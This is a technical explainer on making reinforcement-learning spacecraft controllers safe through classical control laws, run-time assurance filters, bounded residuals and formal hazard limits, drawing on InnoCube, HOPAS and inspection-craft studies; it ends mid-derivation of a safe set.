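# Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement-Learning Controllers for Spacecraft with Classical Control and Enforced Limits

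## Learned and classical controllers on a spacecraft

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a controller by trial and error, usually in simulation, to maximise a numerical reward. For a spacecraft, the trained controller is a neural network, called the learned policy, that turns observations of the craft's state into commands for its wheels or thrusters. Classical controllers do the same job with equations that engineers write down and analyse. The main difference is that engineers can prove in a page of mathematics that a simple classical law will bring an idealised satellite to rest on its target, whereas training a network yields no such proof. This is part of why space agencies have been slow to fly learned controllers. Engineers who want to use one combine it with classical control and with limits that separate software enforces.

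### The control loop

Learned and classical controllers do the same job in a repeating loop. Star trackers, Sun sensors and horizon sensors measure known directions in the sky, magnetometers measure the Earth's field, and gyroscopes measure rotation. An estimator combines these readings to estimate the craft's attitude (its orientation in space) and spin. The controller compares that estimate with the target and computes a command, the actuators carry it out, the craft moves, and the sensors measure again. *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) describes a flight test of a learned controller on InnoCube, a 4.2 kg research satellite on which the loop runs once a second.

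NASA's survey of small-spacecraft technology describes the limits of three common kinds of actuator. A reaction wheel is a motor-driven flywheel that turns the craft one way by speeding up the other way. At its top speed the wheel saturates and can give no more torque in that direction until an external torque removes the stored momentum. Magnetorquers, coils that push against the Earth's magnetic field, often provide that external torque. Their torque is always perpendicular to the field, so they cannot normally hold all three axes by themselves. Thrusters work anywhere and can change the craft's path as well as its attitude, but they use up propellant.

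Other loops sit above this one. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette et al., 2026) describes a typical stack. An operator states an intent, a mission planner picks the tasks, and a task layer requests routes. A guidance layer turns the routes into waypoints, a trajectory layer turns the waypoints into desired positions or attitudes, and a low-level controller turns those into thrust or wheel speeds. A learned policy can replace one of these layers while the rest stay conventional.

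### Attitude and position

Attitude has three degrees of freedom, and controlling position adds three more. Early experiments with learned control have mostly been limited to attitude. Hobbs and colleagues attribute this to easier training and safer testing. A satellite that points the wrong way may lose sunlight on its panels or contact with the ground, but there is usually time to recover. The standard recovery is safe mode, in which onboard software shuts down inessential systems, keeps the heating, radio receiver and basic attitude control running, turns the panels to the Sun and waits for instructions. InnoCube has panels on every long side and gains power even while tumbling, so its controllers can simply switch off instead.

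Switching off the controller near another spacecraft does not ensure safety, because a craft that is drifting towards a space station will keep drifting towards it. Position errors also use up propellant that nobody can replace, and a collision leaves debris in the path of other satellites. Attitude errors can also cause harm. Fast rotation strains InnoCube's flexible antenna rods, a sensor may have to avoid pointing near the Sun, and a thruster on a badly pointed craft pushes it in the wrong direction.

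### A classical law and what its proof covers

The standard classical controller for attitude is the proportional-derivative (PD) law, which imitates a spring and a damper. One term pulls the craft towards the target in proportion to the error, and the other resists rotation. Any difference between two attitudes amounts to a single turn by some angle $\theta$ about some axis $n$. A unit quaternion stores that turn as four numbers, a scalar part $q_s=\cos(\theta/2)$ and a vector part $q_v=n\sin(\theta/2)$. With $\omega$ for the rotation rate, InnoCube's default law for the torque $\tau$ is

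$$\tau = -k_p\,\mathrm{sign}(q_s)\,q_v \;-\; k_d\,(1+q_v^{\top}q_v)\,\omega .$$

The gains are $k_p = 3.99\times10^{-3}$ and $k_d = 1.49\times10^{-2}$, both reduced to about a fifth of these values for the long axis, around which the satellite turns more easily. The sign factor makes the satellite take the shorter rotation to its target, and is needed because $q$ and $-q$ describe the same attitude (Parwana and Kothari, *Quaternions and Attitude Representation*, 2017).

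The stability proof is an argument about energy. Take equal gains on all axes, let $J$ be the matrix of the craft's moments of inertia, and define

$$V=\tfrac12\,\omega^{\top}J\omega+2k_p\,(1-|q_s|).$$

The first part is the energy of rotation and the second is the energy in the imaginary spring, and $V$ is zero only when the craft is at rest on target. Differentiating $V$ and substituting the control law cancels the spring terms and leaves $\dot V=-k_d(1+q_v^{\top}q_v)\,\omega^{\top}\omega$, so $V$ falls whenever the craft rotates. The craft cannot stall short of the target, because the spring still exerts a torque on it when it is at rest with an error remaining. Joshi and Kelkar (1994), in *Three-Axis Stabilization of Spacecraft Using Parameter-Independent Nonlinear Quaternion Feedback*, used a function of this type, known as a Lyapunov function, to prove that a related law is stable.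 Neither law contains $J$, so the result holds even if the estimate of how the satellite's mass is distributed is wrong.

The proof assumes a rigid body, no outside torque, exact measurements, and actuators that immediately deliver any commanded torque. InnoCube cannot meet the last assumption when its pointing error is large. With the gains above, if it is at rest and 60° off target about a short axis, the command is already 2 millinewton-metres, the most its wheel can produce, and larger errors require more. The law may well still work for those errors, but this proof no longer shows that it does. According to *Sliding on Manifolds* (2020), the proof for the simplest quaternion PD law holds for a fixed target, and little can be said about the law's performance when the target rotates.

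Bhat and Bernstein (2000) proved in *A topological obstruction to continuous global stabilization of rotational motion* that no continuous feedback law can make an attitude globally asymptotically stable, because a full turn brings a body back to its starting attitude. Claims of global stability such as Joshi and Kelkar's therefore need a qualification. Their law has two equilibrium quaternions that represent the same physical attitude, and one of them is unstable. This can cause unwinding, in which a body makes unnecessary full turns. For example, under the one-axis law $u=-k\theta-c\omega$, a body that starts at rest at $\theta=4\pi$ is already on target, yet it turns at least twice before settling at the same attitude. The sign factor in InnoCube's law prevents unwinding by making the command jump at half a turn, but Parwana and Kothari point out that this makes the law sensitive to noise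 near the jump.

Even when every assumption holds, the proof covers only the spacecraft's final orientation, not whether a camera sweeps across the Sun during the turn.

### How reinforcement learning produces a policy

Like the PD law, a policy is a function from observations to actions, but it is learned through training rather than written by hand. At each training step, a simulator provides an observation, the network outputs an action, and the simulator advances the spacecraft's state and returns a reward. A learning algorithm then adjusts the network's weights to make highly rewarded actions more likely.

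In the InnoCube experiment, the observation consists of 39 numbers, including the last command and the attitude error, rotation rates, wheel speeds and magnetic field for both the current and the previous second. The action is three numbers between −1 and 1, which the software scales to wheel torques. The reward is highest within about 1° of the target, smaller for approaching it and negative for moving away, with deductions for fast rotation and jerky commands. The final phase of training ran for a billion one-second steps, or more than thirty years of simulated flight.

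The trained network is small. It has three hidden layers of 64 units, and each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result through a fixed curve. One pass takes about 38 milliseconds on the satellite's 40 MHz microcontroller, without special optimisation. Hobbs and colleagues give two to six hidden layers of 32 to 512 units as typical for RL controllers. Training requires far more computation, but it happens on the ground, and the weights normally stay fixed in flight.

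A policy trained in a simulator may behave differently on the real spacecraft. This difference is called the sim-to-real gap, and it comes from dynamics that the simulator leaves out, sensor noise and the limits of real actuators. A more faithful simulator narrows the gap but runs more slowly, which is a problem when training takes thousands to millions of simulated runs. The usual remedy is to vary the simulator during training so that the policy cannot depend on one exact spacecraft. Djebko and colleagues, for example, varied the moments of inertia by up to 15% on each axis. This method covers only the differences that someone thought to include. InnoCube's wheels did not respond to commands for up to about 20 seconds after switch-on, a delay that the simulator did not model. The policy coped, but its training had not guaranteed that it would. A PD law is also designed from a model that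 differs from the real satellite, but its designers can state the assumptions in a sentence.

### Deterministic, predictable, safe

A network with fixed weights is deterministic, so it always returns the same command for the same observation. That makes its behavior predictable only for the exact observations already tested. An engineer can read the PD law and work out what it will command in a state no one has tried, but cannot do this by reading a network's thousands of weights. Neural networks tend to do well between the cases they trained on and badly beyond them, as Djebko and colleagues acknowledge. Testing every combination of InnoCube's 39 inputs, with each set to just a high or a low value, would take about 550 billion trials. Many of those combinations could never occur in orbit, but any test campaign would still cover only a small fraction of the possible observations.

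Safety differs from predictability because it is a property of the whole loop of controller, actuators and physics. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car has not yet broken a rule against collisions, but no driver can stop it in time. A deterministic, predictable controller could put the car in that position every time. An unpredictable policy can still be part of a safe spacecraft if another part of the system keeps its bad commands from reaching the actuators.

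Penalising dangerous behaviour in the reward does not guarantee safety, because a policy that maximises total reward will accept a penalty when the behaviour earns enough to outweigh it. InnoCube's reward includes a penalty that starts when rotation about any axis exceeds 10° per second and grows with the square of the excess. An excess of 1° per second subtracts 5 points and an excess of 10° per second subtracts 500, while perfect pointing at rest earns about 21 points a step. The penalty should make overspeed rare in the situations that training sampled, but it does not make any command impossible, and in an unfamiliar state the network may issue one that the penalty would have discouraged. The mission therefore enforced its actual limit, 20° per second, outside the network, in software that switched the policy off if the satellite exceeded it.

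### What learning might add, and how to contain it

Djebko and colleagues argue for learned controllers on the grounds that classical ones take a long time to design and are sensitive to model errors and changing conditions. This argument is weaker for plain pointing, since a PD-type law can be provably stable without knowing the inertia. It is stronger where the dynamics are highly nonlinear or where one controller has to weigh several aims at once. The network that Hobbs and colleagues flew had to hold a sensor on target, keep the Sun out of the sensor's view and limit control effort, without a plan from the ground. Once trained, a policy makes such trade-offs in a single pass that takes little computation.

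A well-tuned classical law is often good enough. InnoCube's original mission required pointing to within 90° for its navigation antennas and 17° for laser ranging. Its engineers tuned the PD law by hand without particularly aiming for high performance, so that law is a poor benchmark for classical control in general. By comparison, NASA lists an off-the-shelf attitude control unit, of a model that flew to Mars in 2018, whose manufacturer states a pointing accuracy of a few thousandths of a degree.

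Where a learned policy does promise an advantage, engineers can fly it without having to trust it by placing it inside a simpler mechanism that they do trust. This arrangement is called run-time assurance (RTA). The policy outputs a command, and a safety filter passes it on, alters it or hands over to a backup controller. The idea predates learned control, and the untrusted controller can be a person. In May 2016, an F-16 student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the jet's automatic collision-avoidance system rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

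Like that system, which needed no model of the pilot, a filter on a spacecraft needs no model of the network it supervises. As Hobbs and colleagues explain in their tutorial on run-time assurance, engineers verify only the filter, so verification gets no harder as the network becomes more complex, and they need not repeat it after retraining. They still want some confidence in the network itself. The filter's guarantee also depends on a mathematical model of the spacecraft, and it becomes invalid when the real craft departs significantly from that model.

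## Choosing how much authority the learned policy gets

Limiting the learned policy's authority limits the harm it can do, which leaves less for a run-time filter to prevent. Before building the filter, engineers therefore decide which signal in the control loop the policy may set. The policy can set the torque command, a correction to that command, or the target orientation for a turn, or it can only make a suggestion that another program checks and may discard. Giving the policy less authority lets classical analysis cover more of the spacecraft's behaviour but leaves the policy less room to improve that behaviour.

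### Direct command of the actuators

At the highest level of authority, the policy replaces the classical controller and commands the wheels or thrusters directly, as it did on InnoCube. Only the hardware and any clipping in software then limit what the policy can do. Djebko and colleagues list a torque limit of 2 millinewton-metres and a maximum stored momentum of 30 millinewton-metre-seconds for each InnoCube wheel, and these limits hold regardless of how well the policy was trained.

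These limits are loose, though. A wheel starting from rest can spin the satellite at up to about 40° per second about a short axis and 175° per second about the long one (the wheel's stored momentum divided by the satellite's moment of inertia). InnoCube's software switches the policy off at 20° per second. A policy that commanded full torque in one direction would pass that rate after 7.5 seconds about a short axis and 1.7 seconds about the long one. A loop that runs once a second would have only one or two readings in which to detect the long-axis spin before then.

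This design does not limit where the spacecraft points, so all the assurance has to come from limits and filters outside the policy. The advantage is that the design does not reduce performance, because the policy can use the full torque of every wheel and trade performance on one axis for performance on another.

### Full command inside a funnel

Funnel control leaves the policy in charge most of the time and adds a classical feedback law that pushes back when the craft strays. The engineer supplies a reference path and a tolerance around it, the funnel. Let $e$ be the deviation from the path and $1/\varphi$ the tolerance, so that $e_1=\varphi e$ measures how much of the tolerance the craft has used up. A second variable brings in the rate of change of the deviation, and the feedback $u_f$ depends on that variable:

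$$e_2=\varphi\,\dot e+\frac{e_1}{1-\|e_1\|^2},\qquad u_f=-\frac{e_2}{1-\|e_2\|^2}.$$

As $\|e_2\|$ approaches 1, the denominator approaches zero and the push grows without limit, so the deviation never reaches the edge. The law contains no model of the spacecraft, and its proof requires only some structural properties, mainly that a strong enough command always moves the craft in the intended direction.

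Always adding $u_f$ to the policy's command would interfere with the policy even when it was performing well. The combined design therefore multiplies $u_f$ by a factor that stays at zero until $\|e_2\|$ exceeds a threshold, here 0.8. The feedback then stays on for at least a second so that it doesn't switch on and off rapidly.

In a simulated docking manoeuvre, a 300 kg satellite has to bring a two-link robot arm into position within 60 seconds while keeping its body nearly still, by commanding three forces, three torques and three joint motions. A policy trained without the funnel law left the tolerance in every early run. Violations fell only after about 350 training iterations, and although they eventually reached zero in batches of 100 runs, nothing guaranteed that they would stay there. With the funnel law, no run left the tolerance at any stage of training, and by the end the policy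 completed 100 runs without triggering the law.

The guarantee no longer applies once an actuator saturates, because the proof shows only that the corrective command stays finite, not that it stays within what a thruster can deliver. The evidence for the structural properties is numerical and comes from checks on a grid of attitudes with the body tilted by at most 22.5° on each axis. The design also needs a collision-free path before it starts. The policy can improve on that path only within the tolerance, so it cannot switch to a better route on the far side of an obstacle.

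### A bounded correction to a classical command

In residual control, a classical controller computes a torque and the network adds a correction called the residual. If software clips the residual to a fixed maximum $R$ before adding it, an engineer can bound the harm without knowing anything about the network, by treating the clipped residual as an outside disturbance no larger than $R$. The bound holds even if the network is untrained or its weights change in flight.

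InnoCube's PD law makes a convenient example, although the satellite never flew this way. Take rotation about one short axis, with moment of inertia $J=0.0428$ kg m², and cap the residual at $R=2\times10^{-4}$ N m, a tenth of the wheel's maximum. For a pointing error $\theta$ and a residual $r(t)$,

$$J\ddot\theta=-k_p\sin(\theta/2)-k_d\,(1+\sin^2(\theta/2))\,\dot\theta+r(t),\qquad |r(t)|\le R.$$

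Suppose the network pushes constantly with its full allowance. The craft comes to rest where the spring term balances the push:

$$\sin(\theta/2)=\frac{R}{k_p}=\frac{2\times10^{-4}}{3.99\times10^{-3}}=0.0501,\qquad \theta=0.100\ \text{rad}\approx5.7^\circ.$$

It stays there as long as the push lasts, because a PD law has no term that builds up to remove a steady error.

A residual that varies can do slightly worse, in the way that well-timed pushes drive a swing higher. For small angles $\sin(\theta/2)\approx\theta/2$, and the equation becomes that of a damped spring:

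$$J\ddot\theta+k_d\dot\theta+\tfrac12k_p\,\theta=r(t).$$

Its natural frequency is $\omega_n=\sqrt{k_p/2J}=0.216$ radians per second and its damping ratio is $\zeta=k_d/(2J\omega_n)=0.81$. Since $\zeta$ is below 1, a craft pushed from rest overshoots its new resting point a little, by the fraction

$$M=e^{-\pi\zeta/\sqrt{1-\zeta^2}}\approx0.014.$$

The most harmful residual reverses direction every half-cycle of the oscillation, about every 25 seconds, so that each overshoot adds to the next. The contributions form a geometric series, and the largest error is

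$$\theta_{\max}=\frac{2R}{k_p}\cdot\frac{1+M}{1-M}=5.74^\circ\times1.028\approx5.9^\circ.$$

The same method bounds the rotation rate at about 1.1° per second. With these figures, an engineer can widen the margin around the Sun by 6° and leave the network's output unrestricted within its cap.

The bound depends as much on the classical controller as on the cap. InnoCube's loop is heavily damped, so even the worst-timed residual torques raise the error less than 3% above its steady value. With the same stiffness but a damping ratio of 0.2, the factor $(1+M)/(1-M)$ would be 3.2 and the worst error about 18°. The bound also depends on the restoring torque. InnoCube's gains about its long axis are only a fifth as large, so the same cap allows a steady error of 29°, and holding that axis to 5.7° requires lowering the cap to $4\times10^{-5}$ N m.

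Real hardware departs from this model in several ways:

- Sampling matters little at InnoCube's rate. With a one-second cycle the worst error changes by less than 0.2°, even if each command takes effect a full cycle late. Longer delays are another matter. A constant delay of about 3.3 seconds makes the linearised loop unstable, and then no cap on the residual bounds the error.
- Saturation hardly arises near the target, where the combined torque is far below the wheel's 2 millinewton-metres. In a large turn the wheel may clip the total, and the linear calculation no longer holds. The same goes for a wheel that has reached its top speed.
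- Large angles barely affect the resting point, but the 5.9° assumes a craft that starts at rest on target. One that starts 90° away has its whole turn to complete as well. Rotation about one axis also disturbs the others, which a one-axis model leaves out, so large turns need a nonlinear proof or extensive simulation.

The cap also limits what the network can achieve. A residual of at most $R$ can cancel a disturbance of at most $R$, or add the same amount if it pushes the wrong way. InnoCube's body, for example, turned out to act as a magnet with a moment of about 0.46 A m². In a field of 45 microtesla, roughly the strength at high latitudes in low polar orbit, this produces a torque of at most about $2\times10^{-5}$ N m. If that torque were constant, it would hold a short axis about 0.6° off target under the PD law alone. A residual capped at $2.5\times10^{-5}$ N m could remove the error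 or, at worst, raise it to a steady 1.3°. A cap of a tenth of maximum torque would give the network about eight times more authority than this job needs.

Engineers can correct for a constant disturbance more simply by adding an integral term, which accumulates the error and turns the PD law into a PID law. The case for a learned residual depends on disturbances that change in ways an integral term cannot follow.

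### HOPAS: a learned residual meant for orbit

Airbus met such a disturbance in 2020, when unstable friction in the reaction wheels degraded the pointing of Solar Orbiter, a European probe that studies the Sun. Its engineers responded with the Hybrid Online Policy Adaptation Strategy (HOPAS), a small neural network that adds torque to a classical controller's command and keeps learning in flight. ESA's *HOPAS (Hybrid online policy adaptations strategy)* (2022) explains that designers usually leave generous margins for dynamics they do not know exactly, which reduces pointing accuracy. A controller that learns from flight data might recover some of that accuracy. *Enabling AI-in-the-Loop AOCS Algorithms on In-Flight Hardware* (Carrillo Barrenechea, Karsli Terjan and colleagues, 2023) reports that, on a Solar Orbiter simulator, HOPAS pointed almost ten times better than the controller engineers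 had retuned by hand.

HOPAS trains its network with an evolution strategy, which tries random variations of the network's weights, scores each over an episode of flight, and builds the next generation from those that scored best. A network starting from random weights would give random commands, so the classical controller keeps the craft under control from the first second. Operators can also switch the network off and use the classical controller alone.

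The team then prepared HOPAS for OPS-SAT, a shoebox-sized ESA satellite that carried a powerful Linux computer for experiments from outside groups. In simulations with a normally tuned baseline, the average attitude error fell by only 0.0116° after learning. Errors were larger and erratic while the network was still exploring. The baseline normally used only proportional and derivative terms, so adding an integral term might have achieved some of the same improvement. The team aimed to show that a network could learn in flight, not to measure its best performance.

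Carrillo Barrenechea and colleagues do not give a maximum for the network's torque, so the InnoCube calculation cannot be repeated here. They mention safety mechanisms specific to HOPAS but do not describe them. For OPS-SAT, they planned to rely on the satellite's ordinary fault detection, reasoning that operators could easily stop the experiment and that the special mechanism had never triggered in simulation.

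Most of the difficulty lay in the connections between computers. OPS-SAT's off-the-shelf attitude unit provided no way to add a correction to its command, so the team had to write a complete classical controller and run it on the experiment computer. Residual control needs access to the point where the classical and learned torques are summed, and a sealed commercial unit may not provide it. The experiment computer also had trouble getting attitude data. In a three-hour test in orbit, requests took about a second on average and 13.35 seconds at worst, nearly 13% of them failed, and the data bus did not work at all during the last hour.

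These gaps could make a torque cap ineffective. The attitude unit initially accepted only wheel speeds, so the software converted torque into speed by adding it up over time. When data stopped arriving, the software kept adding the last torque, and the accumulated change reached the wheel all at once when the connection recovered. On InnoCube, a residual of $2\times10^{-4}$ N m accumulated this way for 13.35 seconds would be enough to turn the satellite at 3.6° per second, three times the bound derived above. The HOPAS team therefore set the torque to zero whenever the data were not new. In simulations of the baseline alone, this change greatly reduced the errors, which had exceeded 2° after long gaps.

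File corruption on the satellite and problems at the ground station used up much of the remaining time. The flight software ran in orbit and sent a fixed sequence of wheel commands, which exposed a sign error, but ESA's *HOPAS on OPS-SAT* (2022) reports that, as of December 2022, the team had not tested the learning algorithm. The 2023 paper lists closed-loop control in orbit as still to be achieved, and Djebko and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the full loop had run only in simulation and ground tests. HOPAS therefore shows how to build a learned residual and the obstacles to flying one, but provides no flight evidence that the residual improves pointing.

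### Waypoints for a conventional controller

A policy that sets waypoints outputs a target attitude, and a conventional controller commands the torque to turn the spacecraft there. The network that Hobbs and colleagues flew worked this way. The tracking loop keeps its stability proof and its torque limits. Because it tolerates errors in the estimated inertia, it also shields the network from part of the sim-to-real gap.

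The policy can still choose any destination, and a tracking controller will point a camera at the Sun if commanded to. Checking each waypoint against a list of forbidden directions is not enough, because the path between two allowed waypoints can cross a forbidden direction. For example, two attitudes can each hold the camera 50° from the Sun, on opposite sides, and the shortest turn between them sweeps the camera across the Sun. Similarly, a straight line between two safe position waypoints can pass through a space station.

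Moving the waypoint too often can also undermine the tracking proof, because the proof assumes a fixed target. InnoCube's linearised loop takes about 23 seconds to remove 98% of an error, so it would never settle if the policy sent a new waypoint every five seconds. Hobbs and colleagues ran into this problem in ground tests on the flight processor, which showed that they had to send waypoints less often so that the craft could settle between turns.

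That wait is one way the design reduces performance. The policy cannot turn the spacecraft faster than the tracking controller allows, and it cannot respond to changes that happen faster than the interval between waypoints. It is better suited to slow decisions, such as how far to turn a sensor from its target as the Sun approaches, than to precise pointing against vibration.

Working at this level also restricts the choice of safety filter. Hobbs and colleagues explain that a filter that can change only the waypoint must be either a command governor, which alters the requested target before the tracking controller receives it, or a switch to another source of commands. Such filters tend to intervene unnecessarily and cannot directly enforce limits on torque or speed. An engineer with access to the torque command can combine several limits in one filter and change the command less. Giving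 the network less authority can therefore make the supervision cruder, especially if different suppliers built the layers.

### A starting guess for an optimiser

The network has the least authority when it only helps another program to start. A trajectory optimiser looks for the states $x_k$ and commands $u_k$ that minimise a cost, such as propellant, while satisfying constraints at every time step:

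$$\min_{x,u}\ \sum_k \ell(x_k,u_k)\quad\text{subject to}\quad x_{k+1}=f(x_k,u_k),\quad |u_k|\le u_{\max},\quad g(x_k)\le 0.$$

Here $f$ is the model of the spacecraft's motion and $g$ describes the regions it must avoid. Obstacles and rotation make the problem hard to solve directly. A common method, sequential convex programming, starts from a guessed trajectory and replaces the difficult constraints with simple approximations around it. It solves this easier problem, uses the solution as the next guess, and repeats until the trajectory stops changing. A poor first guess leads to many rounds, which a slow flight computer may not have time for. A network can take the start, the goal and the obstacles as input and produce a first guess, called a warm start, that is close to the final solution.

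A team at Stanford tested this on Astrobee, a cube-shaped robot that flies inside the International Space Station. The network learned from trajectories that an optimiser had already computed. This is supervised learning, but a policy trained by RL could supply the guess in the same way.

The optimiser enforces the constraints regardless of the source or quality of the guess. If it reports a feasible solution, that trajectory stays within the torque limits and outside the keep-out regions in the model, to within the solver's tolerance. The guarantee covers only the time steps that the optimiser checks, so a fast craft could clip the corner of an obstacle between two steps unless the engineer adds a margin. The guarantee also depends on the accuracy of $f$ and on a tracking controller that follows the planned path closely.

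The network's guess still influences which solution the optimiser finds. If one route passes to the left of an obstacle and another to the right, the optimiser usually settles on the side where it started, even when the other route is shorter. A bad guess can also keep it from finding any solution in the time available. The network mostly adds speed, and the computer still has to run the optimiser, which takes far more computation than a single pass through a small policy.

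No guess can guarantee that the optimiser will find an answer in time, so the software needs a safe action for when it doesn't. A robot drifting slowly through a cabin can stop and try again, but a spacecraft closing on a station needs an escape manoeuvre that is still possible from wherever it is when the optimiser fails.

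## Turning hazards into limits the spacecraft can always keep

Software can check a policy's commands only against limits written as numbers. To set these limits, engineers work out what could harm the spacecraft or its neighbours, choose a measurable quantity that shows how close the harm is, and set a threshold. They must also make sure the spacecraft can keep within the limit, because it cannot stop or turn instantly.

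### Finding the hazards

In a failure mode, effects and criticality analysis (FMECA), engineers list the ways each part of the spacecraft can fail, trace what each failure does to the rest of the craft and the mission, and rate how severe and how likely the result is. They combine these ratings into a criticality and deal with the most critical failures first. Suppose the valve of a 1 N thruster sticks open on a 12 kg inspection craft. If the craft is far from anything else, this wastes propellant. If it is at rest 10 m from a station and the thruster pushes it that way, they collide in about 15 seconds unless another thruster opposes the push.

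A neural network, unlike a valve, can fail in more ways than anyone can list. A cautious hazard analysis therefore assumes that a learned policy may output any command its interface allows, at the worst possible moment.

FMECA can miss accidents in which no part fails. If the Sun moves behind a target that a camera is tracking, it may blind the camera even though every component works as designed. Engineers therefore also work backwards from the accidents they want to avoid. Hobbs and colleagues list collision, fuel depletion, structural damage, thermal problems and loss of control. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes a hazard analysis that covers accidents, hazards, their causes, the risk and possible mitigations. Engineers typically record these in a hazard log. In *Run Time Assurance for Simultaneous Constraint Satisfaction During Spacecraft Attitude Maneuvering*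 (2024), McQuinn, Hamilton and colleagues based the attitude limits they enforced in simulation on the concerns of satellite operators.

The analysis usually produces sentences such as "the craft shall slow down as it approaches". Etumi, Taylor and Farrell (2025) point out in *Towards A Catalogue of Requirement Patterns for Space Robotic Missions* that natural language is ambiguous and unsuitable for formal verification. The example above does not specify how slow the craft must be at each distance, or whether it can brake hard enough to comply. Settling that requires a model of how the craft moves.

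### How one spacecraft moves near another

Dunlap, van Wijk and Hobbs (2023), in *Run Time Assurance for Autonomous Spacecraft Inspection*, wrote out limits for small craft inspecting a passive target. They measured position from the target, with $x$ pointing away from the Earth, $y$ along the target's direction of motion and $z$ perpendicular to its orbital plane. The Clohessy-Wiltshire equations describe the inspector's motion in this frame:

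$$\ddot x=3n^2x+2n\dot y+\frac{F_x}{m},\qquad \ddot y=-2n\dot x+\frac{F_y}{m},\qquad \ddot z=-n^2z+\frac{F_z}{m}.$$

One dot means a rate of change and two dots an acceleration. The inspector's mass $m$ is 12 kg, and each thrust component $F_x$, $F_y$ and $F_z$ can reach 1 N in either direction. The mean motion $n$ is the angle that the target sweeps around the Earth each second, here 0.001027 radians, which gives an orbit of 102 minutes. The $2n$ terms appear because the frame turns with the orbit, and the $n^2$ terms because gravity differs slightly at the two craft's positions.

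These terms are small, but their effects accumulate. A craft released at rest 100 m above the target ends up 3.8 km behind it one orbit later, and one released at rest 100 m to the side, along $z$, swings back and hits the target in less than half an hour.

The equations assume a target in a circular orbit, a separation much smaller than the distance to the Earth, and a nearly constant mass. They leave out air drag and the unevenness of the Earth's gravity.

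### Writing the limits as inequalities

By convention, each limit is a function of the state that is zero or positive when the spacecraft obeys the limit. Let $p=(x,y,z)$ be the inspector's position and $v$ its velocity.

**A keep-out sphere** prevents collision:

$$\|p\|-(r_d+r_c)\ge 0.$$

Here $r_d$ and $r_c$ are the radii of spheres around the inspector and the target, both 5 m in the 2023 study.

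**A speed limit that grows with distance** makes the craft slow down as it approaches:

$$\nu_0+\nu_1\|p\|-\|v\|\ge 0.$$

The constant $\nu_0$ is the speed allowed at the target, 0.2 m/s, and $\nu_1$ sets how quickly the limit rises with distance. With $\nu_1=2n$, the limit at 100 m is 0.41 m/s. This limit alone does not prevent contact, so it is suitable for docking, but an inspecting spacecraft also needs the keep-out sphere.

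**A Sun exclusion cone** protects a sensor:

$$\arccos(\hat b\cdot\hat s)-\frac{\alpha}{2}-\beta\ge 0.$$

The unit vector $\hat b$ points along the sensor's line of sight and $\hat s$ points towards the Sun, so the arccosine is the angle between them. The sensor's field of view is $\alpha$, and $\beta$ is a buffer. *Run Time Assured Reinforcement Learning for Six Degree-of-Freedom Spacecraft Inspection* (Dunlap, Bennett and colleagues, 2024) set $\alpha$ to 60° and $\beta$ to 10°, so the line of sight had to stay at least 40° from the Sun. The 2023 study assumed that the sensor always faced the target, so the same hazard became a limit on position. The inspector could not fly where the target lay in front of the Sun.

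**Passively safe drift** protects the target if the inspector loses power:

$$\min_{0\le t\le T}\|p_{\text{drift}}(t)\|-(r_d+r_c)\ge 0.$$

The path $p_{\text{drift}}(t)$ is the solution of the Clohessy-Wiltshire equations with no thrust, starting from the current position and velocity. Dunlap and colleagues checked it for $T=500$ seconds and noted that only an infinite $T$ guarantees safety for all time. For example, the craft at rest 100 m to the side passes the check because it is still 87 m away after 500 seconds of drift, but it enters the keep-out sphere after about 24 minutes. The 500-second check therefore protects the target only if someone can restore control soon afterwards.

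The remaining limits are mostly simple thresholds. The table's range and fuel values come from the 2023 study, the antenna limit from McQuinn and colleagues, and the others from the 2024 inspection study by Dunlap and colleagues.

| Hazard | Limit | Value in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive spin | Rotation rate about each axis | At most 2° per second |
| Overheating | Temperature of one face | At most 10 °C |
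| Loss of power | Energy in the battery | At least 1 kJ |
| Loss of contact | Angle between antenna and Earth | At most 90° |
| Drifting out of range | Distance from the target | At most 1,000 m |
| Exhausted fuel | Total change of velocity from thrust | At most 20 m/s |

A limit can be mathematically correct and still fail to prevent the hazard. The simulated craft draws 15 watts, so a reserve of 1 kJ lasts 67 seconds without sunlight. That is enough in the simulation, which assumes the Earth never blocks the Sun. Half an hour in the Earth's shadow would take 27 kJ, so a real mission would need a much higher threshold.

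The fuel limit needs separate treatment because the craft burns fuel to obey the other limits. If a filter stopped all thrust at the 20 m/s fuel limit, it could no longer prevent a collision. Dunlap and colleagues therefore had a backup controller take over before the fuel ran out and steer the craft onto an ellipse around the target that it could follow without thrust. The craft stays clear of the target on such an ellipse, though not all the other limits hold.

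### Hard and soft limits

With this many limits, some will conflict. For example, turning the solar panels toward the Sun to charge the battery may also point a camera at the Sun. Engineers therefore distinguish hard limits, which the craft must never break, from soft limits, which it may break when it has no alternative.

Soft limits let the filter find a command when no command satisfies every limit, but designers have to rank the limits. McQuinn and colleagues made the antenna limit soft, because a satellite needs to face a ground station only during scheduled contacts. In one run, the craft broke that limit and kept the rest. When they repeated the run with the Sun limit soft instead, the craft pointed its sensor too close to the Sun. The 2024 study by Dunlap and colleagues made only the keep-out sphere hard. A mission whose camera could not survive direct sunlight would need to rank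 the Sun limit higher than that study did.

The task can also serve as a soft limit. In the CubeSat flight that Hobbs and colleagues describe, the network kept the sensor at least 45° from the Sun and dropped the requirement to point within 30° of the target direction as the Sun approached that direction.

### Why obeying a limit now is not enough

Take a craft moving in a straight line towards a keep-out sphere, and ignore orbital motion. It has a mass of 12 kg and a 1 N thruster, so it can brake at $a=1/12=0.083$ m/s². From a speed $v$ it needs a distance of

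$$d_{\text{stop}}=\frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

At 1 m/s that is 6.0 m. At 2 m/s it is 24 m, because doubling the speed quadruples the distance.

Suppose the craft is 7 m from the sphere and closing at 1 m/s, and the policy thrusts towards the target for one more second. The craft covers 1.04 m and speeds up to 1.083 m/s. It is still 5.96 m outside the sphere and has broken no limit, but it now needs 7.04 m to stop. Even with full braking from now on, it will cross the boundary at 0.42 m/s.

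The states that satisfy every limit at the present moment form the allowable set. The safe set is the smaller set of states from which some sequence of allowed commands can keep every limit satisfied indefinitely. In this example, with $d$ for the distance left to the sphere, the allowable set is every state with $d\ge0$, and the safe set is every state with

$$\sqrt{2ad}-v\ge 0.$$

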